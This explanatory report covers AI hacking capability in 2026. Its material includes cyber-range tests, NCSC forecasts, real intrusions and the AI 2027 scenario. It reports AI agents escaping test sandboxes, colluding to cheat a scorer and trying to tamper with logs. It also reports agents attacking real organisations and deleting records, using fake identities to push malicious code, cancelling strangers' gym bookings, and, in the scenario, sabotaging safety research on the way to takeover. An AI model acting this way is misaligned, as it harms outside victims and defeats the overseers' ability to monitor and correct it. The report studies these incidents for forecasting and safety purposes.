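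The researchers also saw one model use progress that another model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. An organisation that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may therefore make the next one cheaper.

RAND's puzzles are single tasks against targets that do not respond, so they test a narrower ability than the ranges do. The results matter for the June warning because they bear on how many people could carry out attacks. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". They add that testing only attacks leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

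### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest range to date. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on security, helped review its architecture. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, and a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*.

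The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists protections including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that guards each machine against malicious activity. Security experts also reviewed the design for weaknesses. AISI did not build in a route to the goal, so any way through had to be one that the designers and reviewers had missed or failed to close.

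AISI tested three OpenAI models. It gave each model one objective, to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, and no further guidance. The models had no internet access and no login credentials for the network.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
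| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took almost three times as long. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its median run used 73 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that Mythos Preview had available for each attempt at The Last Ones.

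GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate may be below 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty. Even 78% would be far above Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 on an easier range seven months earlier.

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is even sharper. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Still, there had been little sign of such a gap on simpler tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol averaged 94% on short simulations of network attacks and scored 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both.

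Small differences of this kind can have a large effect on a long attack. An attacker that gets one try at each of 30 steps has a 16% chance of finishing if it is 94% reliable per step, and a 74% chance if it is 99% reliable. This is only an illustration, because Irregular's scores do not measure reliability on the steps of Zero Energy, and agents can often retry. But it suggests why a range can go from unsolved to always solved within a few months, and why shorter tests may give forecasters little warning.

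CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing the Astra models' work as "original and experimental security research". The models formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, tested them by experiment, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, where models could succeed by applying known methods to a weakness that somebody had left for them.

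Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Some news coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months of human work, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent those months building the test, so the comparison doesn't show how AI attackers differ from human ones. AISI also cannot precisely quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, which makes the result difficult to place on the trend lines for task length.

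### How much the test conditions helped the models

AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, so the results do not measure what a criminal could do with an ordinary account. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted wider access. The company offers a more permissive version only to approved security specialists and monitors their use.

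This limit matters a great deal for forecasts of crime in the next few months, because an attacker has to get past the safeguards or find another model. It hardly matters for forecasts of what AI systems are capable of, since safeguards block the use of a skill without removing it. It also hardly matters for forecasts of loss of control, which have to allow for a system running without its usual restrictions, as happened in the incidents of summer 2026.

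The lack of defenders is a more serious gap. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had planned in April to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and Zero Energy only partly fulfils that plan. The models succeeded by experimenting, which could be a handicap against a live team because every failed experiment gives the team a chance to notice the attack.

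Irregular's tests of evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, give a further reason for caution. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though one of them solved Zero Energy in every completed run and the other never did. Progress in breaking into networks has apparently not brought the same progress in doing so unnoticed.

However, a security team can stop an attack only if it acts in time. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. An organisation whose staff check alerts only during office hours would be little better protected than the simulated company.

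AISI also misconfigured the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but in effect they began like an intruder who already has a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that they can take over a network from within, but not that they can break into one from the internet.

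This weakens the result less than it may seem. Real intruders often get a foothold without much technical skill, for example by tricking an employee. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the extra access and failed every time, so the error did not make the range easy. In the next version, AISI will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

The range was also easier to attack than a well-run network in some smaller ways. AISI turned off several Windows security features, including one that protects stored credentials, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The software updates dated from before September 2026, so the systems were at least two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, though many real organisations are further behind.

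The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems. This could have made it easier to attack, because the models had fewer places to get lost, or harder, because they had fewer careless employees and forgotten machines to exploit. Most corporate networks now include cloud services, so success on Zero Energy may not carry over to them.

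AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker. This is a fair point about the models' general ability, but they could still do worse on a real network, where some of the conditions that helped them would be missing.

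### Which kind of AI hacking the result supports

Zero Energy is strong evidence that AI can attack a whole network unaided if it starts with some internal access and nobody responds. The Last Ones had already supported a weaker claim, about a poorly defended network with a planted route. The new result is also relevant to a gap that Dubber and Lazar saw in mid-2025, when AI attack tools still lacked a reliable planner to direct them. The Astra models received only a goal and planned the attack themselves.

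The result gives little support to the most demanding claim, that AI can sustain a campaign for weeks against defenders who fight back. The test ended when the model gained administrative control. AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage on a live network, and a long campaign requires at least the first two.

OpenAI's own threshold for this kind of ability is called Critical, and a model can reach it in two ways. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November, and AISI says that its own results support the rating. AISI's results are evidence mainly for the second criterion,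 because Zero Energy was one simulated network and the first criterion concerns many real systems.

Irregular's assessment appears to contradict this. It found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that the ability "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI, however, saw the same model defeat a hardened network 11 times. The most likely explanation is that the testers set different standards for hardening. Zero Energy followed many good defensive practices, but it lacked some Windows protections and recent updates, and had no security team. Claims that AI can beat "hardened" targets are therefore hard to interpret unless the tester lists the defences.

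### The National Cyber Security Centre's judgement

The NCSC published its own assessment, Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on the same day as the test results. Its judgement is more careful than its title. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as calling it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks.

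The NCSC does not say how large that proportion is. It thinks the networks most at risk are those that fail to meet Cyber Essentials, a British scheme of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It expects that such attacks would probably be detectable, and it warns against reading the test as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The agency's assessment is close to what the tests support, though applying results from a simulated network to real ones still requires judgement.

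The agency also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. It draws on AISI's estimate of how far they trail the best closed models, which KBY Technologies reports as four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra launched in November, so a matching open-weight model would arrive between March and May 2027 if that lag holds. Open-weight models can already complete easier attacks of this kind. TechInformed reported in August 2026 that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack.

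This forecast could be wrong if the jump to the Astra models proves harder to copy than earlier advances. But the NCSC's advice does not depend on the exact month. The agency tells organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to disconnect systems that don't need internet access, and to install updates on the rest within hours.

### How the June prediction has fared

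The Five Eyes agencies were right about models' abilities. Less than five months after their warning, models had gone from solving weakly defended ranges with a planted route to solving a hardened range with no planted route. The agencies also predicted progress better than the people building the tests. AISI must have begun work on Zero Energy by mid-June, so while the agencies were warning of "months", AISI was building a range that it expected to remain unsolved for much longer than it did.

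The agencies were partly predicting a change that was already under way. Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in April, and a later version had completed Cooling Tower in May.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that software makers had issued security updates at record rates since the warning. By November, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. These fixes protect only the organisations that install them. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders because their problems are all technical, while defenders also have to keep the business running and persuade colleagues to accept changes.

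NTD's stronger version, in which AI overwhelms existing defences, has not come true. In September there had been no rise in attacks to match the rise in security updates. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported the same at the start of November, when Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that such a rise was a real prospect "in the coming months". Later that month the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks that used AI, but this does not show that defences had collapsed.

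Horne's warning moved the window for serious harm from June to November, and a prediction of "months" can keep moving like this indefinitely. The NCSC is also not an independent judge of the June statement, because its parent agency, GCHQ, belongs to the alliance that made it. The end of 2027 would be a fair deadline for the stronger prediction, that AI would overwhelm most organisations with ordinary protections within months. If the NCSC's date for open-weight models is right, criminals will by then have had Zero Energy's level of skill without safeguards, perhaps for more than six months. If most of these organisations are still keeping intruders out at that point, the prediction will have been wrong.

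## Real attacks carried out largely or wholly by AI

AI systems have been attacking real organisations since at least September 2025. In a campaign that month, people chose the targets and AI did most of the work. In 2026, models attacked outside organisations during hacking tests, though no person had chosen those organisations as targets. Both kinds of attack help show when AI became able to hack autonomously, but only the 2026 attacks, which nobody ordered, bear directly on loss of control.

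### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and traced it to a group that it believes, with high confidence, worked for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

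People chose every target, built the software that ran the attacks, and tricked the model into treating the work as defensive. The model then surveyed each target's systems, found weaknesses, broke in, stole private data and sorted it by value to spies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The company banned the accounts and notified victims over the next ten days.

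Security researchers outside Anthropic doubted this account. Some complained that the company had published none of the technical traces other defenders needed to confirm the intrusions. Others, who had found the same models clumsy in their own work, questioned whether attackers could get so much more out of them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, because it argued that the abilities behind the attack made Claude crucial for defence. A day after publication, it corrected a claim about speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

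Even an exact percentage would be hard to interpret, because an AI system that does 90% of the work may still depend completely on people to choose the victims and decide when to go further. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI could do most of the work of an intrusion by autumn 2025, but not that it could carry one out without human operators.

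### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had entered part of the systems that run its live service. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know whose system it was or which model powered it, and it reported the intrusion to the police.

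Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products. The test environment had no direct internet access, but from 8 July the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in supporting software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. No person chose the target or directed the attack.

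The agents needed less than 13 hours to go from their first commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrative access in several groups of servers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they took production credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on four more services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further. Much of the attack happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

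OpenAI let outside investigators examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, says about 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI had kept them in separate test environments, but they found a way to exchange messages. Within four hours they had a method of cheating on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days looking for ways to make the automatic scorer accept it, including attempts to tamper with logs. OpenAI had at first described the agents' aim more simply, as stealing the solutions.

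The investigation also showed that people at OpenAI had repeatedly missed or underestimated the problem. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on duty traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, OpenAI took the service offline and closed the route they had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate and reach the internet. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alarm about agents inside its own network, OpenAI finally found stolen credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

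Hugging Face did better, partly by using AI itself. An AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, which was carried out by models whose safeguards OpenAI had turned off. AI agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The company first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. It switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

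### The cases at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. In each of the six, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, built by Irregular, gave it access. The models had their usual safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products.

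| Model | How it came to its victim | Harm | Response to signs that the victim was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed | Stole a security company's credentials and entered its database | Maintained that everything was simulated, and continued |
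| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 systems after failing to reach its target | Broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the victim was real, and stopped |

Nobody at Anthropic chose these victims or intervened during the attacks. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The models mostly used basic methods, so the attacks were less technically impressive than the one on Hugging Face, but they show that an intrusion can go unnoticed even when it takes little skill.

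In August Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other incident as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. We can't infer from this rate how often a model would attack a real organisation if it had the chance, because it may never have had that chance in most of the runs.

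Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) describes a Meta model that found ways around another company's digital security. Meta blamed a configuration error in the test environment that allowed internet access, according to Ynetnews' *Everyone is talking about AI ‘escaping’*.

### The AI Security Institute's own test

AISI's incident differed because the institute had deliberately given agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI found that no agent had tried to break out of its test environment, although some press accounts described the incident as an escape.

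UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, counts 19 actions against outside people or organisations during a test of seven models, which comprised 122 runs on two practice networks. The actions occurred in 10 of the runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

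If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to misbehave, a difference this large in that direction would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The true uncertainty is greater because the runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because individual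 people were vigilant.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and ended all the runs within an hour. By then the behaviour had gone on for up to three days, because nobody was monitoring the test as it ran.

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident in October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines why Mythos 5 acted as it did. The researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and varied what the model knew. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned that its victims were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for that conclusion. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5,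 but models from other companies showed it too.

Real attacks by AI make it harder to dismiss bad behaviour in tests. Before they happened, a tester who saw a model attack somebody while reasoning that "this is only a simulation" could regard the attack as harmless role play. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such an attack as important evidence of misalignment, because a model may conclude whatever lets it continue, whether or not the evidence supports it.

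### Early losses of control or failures of test design

People disagree about how to interpret the incidents of summer 2026. Noam Schwartz, head of the Israeli AI security company Alice, told Ynetnews that the AI had not gone out of control. He said it "did exactly what it was told" and had not escaped, because there was a hole in its sandbox. Anthropic took a similar but milder view in July, judging its three cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

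Much evidence supports this view. The developers and testers had removed protections that customers' models normally have and told the models to hack something. OpenAI notes that AISI's instructions named the networks that agents could attack but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Some of the tasks were also impossible or seemed so. In several of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. At OpenAI, the 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their illicit messages. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' models use, the models' tendency to attack outside the task fell more than 100-fold.

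Anthropic nevertheless changed its mind in September, after studying the cases in more depth. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown single pieces of output from the incident without the preceding context. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to carry on, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

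The same experiments weakened Anthropic's most encouraging finding from July, that its newest model had stopped once it recognised a real victim. In most of the reruns that model continued to attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic did find that later models behaved better in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The later models attacked only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave with real victims.

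Schwartz's description fits the OpenAI case worst. The "hole" was a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, so the agents had to discover it. OpenAI also traced part of the behaviour to training, which had sometimes rewarded models for cheating or for probing the systems around them. In one training run, this probing became more common over time. OpenAI calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", which is fair in that many things had to go wrong together. Such scenarios may become less unusual, though, because companies will keep testing powerful models without safeguards and giving them tasks that turn out to be impossible.

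A small case from Australia suggests that such behaviour can also occur outside tests. Ynetnews, citing the broadcaster ABC, reports that Andrew Beard asked an agent running on Claude to book a fitness class. The agent found a weakness in the gym's booking system, reserved far more classes than the rules allowed and cancelled other customers' bookings to make room. It could not restore the cancelled bookings. Nobody had asked it to hack anything or set it up for a hacking test.

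The models could reach outsiders because of how the tests were designed, but they attacked because they were misaligned. Properly sealed tests would have prevented the harm without making the models any safer. The models clearly acted against their overseers' wishes, but loss of control also requires that the overseers could not readily stop them, which is much more doubtful. AISI needed an hour to stop them. OpenAI halted the ExploitGym runs soon after it understood the alarm of 19 July, although its earlier fix had lasted only a few days. On Apollo Research's scale, all the incidents are probably only Deviations. The main failure was that people did not notice or understand what the models were doing, and a more harmful system could do much more damage during such a delay.

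### The rise in attacks by people using AI agents

Criminals and spies were meanwhile using agents on purpose. The Israeli security company Dream reported in the summer that human attackers had used eight AI agents to attack government systems in an East Asian country. According to Ynetnews, the agents mapped 21 systems, took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 records, changing their approach as they went. People chose the country and launched the agents, which then worked largely on their own. Dream, which sells protection to governments, was the only source for its account, as Anthropic was for its own in 2025.

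Better evidence of a general rise came on 24 November, when the NCSC reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed models. The agency found that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that their methods were not new. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

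AI can increase the damage from attacks by making them cheaper, even if it does not make them more sophisticated. Suppose a gang can afford to attack 100 companies and gets into two. If AI cuts the cost of an attack by 90%, the gang can attack 1,000 companies for the same money and get into 20. The NCSC's finding is therefore reassuring for an organisation that installs updates and monitors its network, but not for a country where many organisations do neither.

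Figures from Japan show a steeper rise but are harder to interpret. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, October would have had about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the monthly level in spring. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the regulator counts breaches whether or not AI was involved, and a single flaw in widely used software can lead to hundreds of reports at once.

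On 5 December, the FBI warned operators of critical infrastructure that campaigns using AI had been targeting their sectors around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning does not establish how many attacks succeeded. Together, the British, Japanese and American reports make it likely that AI-assisted attacks became common in autumn 2026, about a year after the espionage campaign. None of the reports describes an attack that AI began without people.

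### The date of autonomous hacking

By January 2026, AI systems could break into some real organisations unaided. By July, OpenAI's agents could take over large parts of Hugging Face's live systems, using previously unknown flaws. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence than AISI's later Zero Energy result in one respect, because the company had real defenders and the agents began outside its network.

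Both dates are upper bounds. Anthropic found the January attack seven months after it happened, and only because it was preparing records for METR. Other companies' records may contain earlier attacks that no one has noticed, so a forecaster who scores predictions by the date of the first public report will tend to date the ability too late.

The July date also needs qualification. OpenAI's agents could draw on an unreleased model, a great deal of computing power and the discoveries of about 1,200 agents, which a criminal group would have struggled to match at the time. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents "acting offensively without authorization", but its own description of the agents' aims suggests their autonomy was narrow. They chose the victim and made the plan after a person had given them the task of hacking.

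Hugging Face also shut the agents out within days, while OpenAI was still running hacking tests. None of these incidents is therefore a confirmed example of the most demanding kind of AI hacking, a campaign that lasts for weeks against defenders who fight back.

### Why a contained incident is weak evidence of irreversible loss

Nate Soares, who heads a non-profit concerned with the long-term risks of superintelligence, told The Star's *When AI goes rogue* that the hacks showed AI agents were willing to seize useful resources, which might next be energy or computing power. "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also based a warning on the Hugging Face attack.

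The attack went part of the way from hacking to irreversible loss of control. The agents acted against their overseers' wishes and gained accounts and servers that OpenAI did not control. On 19 July, after a repair, a different OpenAI model regained administrative access using secret keys that earlier agents had left in a shared store. Software that leaves such keys behind can be hard to remove completely, even if each agent runs for only a short time.

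The later steps are missing, however. The models still ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could end the attack by ending the tests. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to copy themselves elsewhere. OpenAI found that its agents had tried to deceive the automatic scorer, but saw little sign that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Veiga quotes, finds early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It calls the likelihood and timing of that risk "unusually ambiguous".

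An incident like this should raise a forecast of irreversible loss of control only a little, because it was likely to happen whether or not such a loss is coming. Suppose a forecaster gives irreversible loss a 10% chance, and thinks a contained incident of this kind had a 90% chance of occurring by now if the loss is coming and a 60% chance if it is not. The incident should raise her estimate to about 14%. Someone who had thought such incidents very unlikely if no such loss was coming should raise their estimate much more. Much of the disagreement about the summer of 2026 may come from differences in what people expected beforehand.

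Successful containment is weak evidence of safety for a similar reason. People stopped these systems because the systems did little to hide, and incidents become public only if somebody detects them. A case in which people tried to shut a system down and failed for some time would be more informative. The closest case is OpenAI's shutdown of the family of research models behind the attack. OpenAI reported the job complete by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. Nothing suggests that this version was resisting or hiding. OpenAI had overlooked it on its own computers, where a search is far easier than on the open internet.

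## The AI 2027 scenario and its dates for hacking and takeover

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of how people might lose the ability to shut AI systems down before the end of 2027. In every incident of 2026, people could still do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. His co-authors were the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and the researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and wrote two endings, one in which the leading company races on and one in which it slows down.

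*AI 2027* was meant as a prediction, but not as its authors' median forecast. When they published it, 2027 was their modal year for human-level AI, the single year they thought most likely, and their medians were somewhat later. The mode can be much earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of later years. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029. Her modal year is 2027, but she reaches 50% only at the end of 2029. Lifland's median for the first big milestone, fully automated coding, was 2030. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a specific one gives people something to test.

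### The story and its dates

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. The right-hand column below gives the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms relative to its speed without AI.

| Date | What happens | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a good coder and hacker, speeds up OpenBrain's research | 1.5× |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 could, if it escaped, hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection | 3× |
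| February 2027 | Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers; China steals it | 3× |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human coders | 4× |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add | 10× |
| August 2027 | AI outperforms the best human AI researchers | 25× |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 secretly works against OpenBrain | 50× |
| October 2027 | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 (race ending) | 50× |
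| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 1,000× |

Hacking matters in this scenario mostly because of how people react to it. Agent-2's hacking skill convinces the American government that AI is a weapon, and China's theft of the model makes both countries less willing to slow down. OpenBrain later puts Agent-4, its best hacker, in charge of its cybersecurity. Agent-4 never breaks out of its data centre. It has no reason to, because OpenBrain trusts it to design its successor.

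In the scenario, humans lose control of AI after deciding to keep using Agent-4. In September, researchers find that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests it may have been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its work requires. The evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind, so a joint committee of company and government representatives decides to carry on after some quick fixes. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

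The slowdown ending starts from the same meeting, but people stay in control. October 2027 is therefore the last date from which the scenario shows people keeping control. The race ending runs to mid-2030, when the AI kills everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In that ending, the loss of control becomes irreversible between those dates, probably near the first, since by December 2027 people face an opponent that outthinks them at everything.

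The scenario depends heavily on the assumption that, from Agent-3 onwards, the AIs think in strings of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 concedes that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice bad goals much more easily, and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

### How faster research compresses the calendar

AI 2027 describes an intelligence explosion as a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the research produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. It expresses this speedup as a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

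AI 2027 dates each milestone by estimating how long human researchers alone would take to reach it from the previous one, then dividing by the expected speed-up from AI. A two-year gap shrinks to about ten weeks with a 10x speed-up and two weeks with a 50x speed-up.

The effect over several months is large. Take 4× for March to May 2027, 10× for June and July, 25× for August, and 50× for September and October:

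(3 × 4) + (2 × 10) + (1 × 25) + (2 × 50) = 157 months

OpenBrain thus does about 13 years of work on algorithms in eight months, almost two thirds of it in the last two months. Total progress speeds up by less, because only about half of it comes from better algorithms. The other half comes from added computing power, which grows at its normal pace. Averaging the two halves gives about seven years of total progress in the same eight months.

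A multiplier also can't add to what there is to discover. If human researchers would have hit hard limits after five years, research running a hundred times faster would hit the same limits in about 18 days, and progress would stop there.

AI 2027 describes its forecast for 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because the forecast for those years mostly extends existing trends in a straight line. For 2027, it says that AI could plausibly progress from the level of a research engineer to superintelligence five times faster or slower than in the scenario, in ten weeks, for example, or five years.

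### The objection from computing power

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments take chips and time. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results, in which case the feedback loop would stall soon after it starts.

The authors accept much of this objection and say the scenario already allows for it. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its research goes only four times faster. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at 50 times human speed, which equals the thinking time of 15 million people, but research goes only 50 times faster. The second reply, given in a passage about *AI 2027* on Alexander's blog, is that smarter researchers get more from the same chips. About half of AI's growth since 2020 came from using computing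 power more efficiently.

These replies show that a bottleneck need not stop the explosion, but they do not show that the discount is right. The figure of 50 is a judgement, because nobody has seen 15 million researchers share one company's computers.

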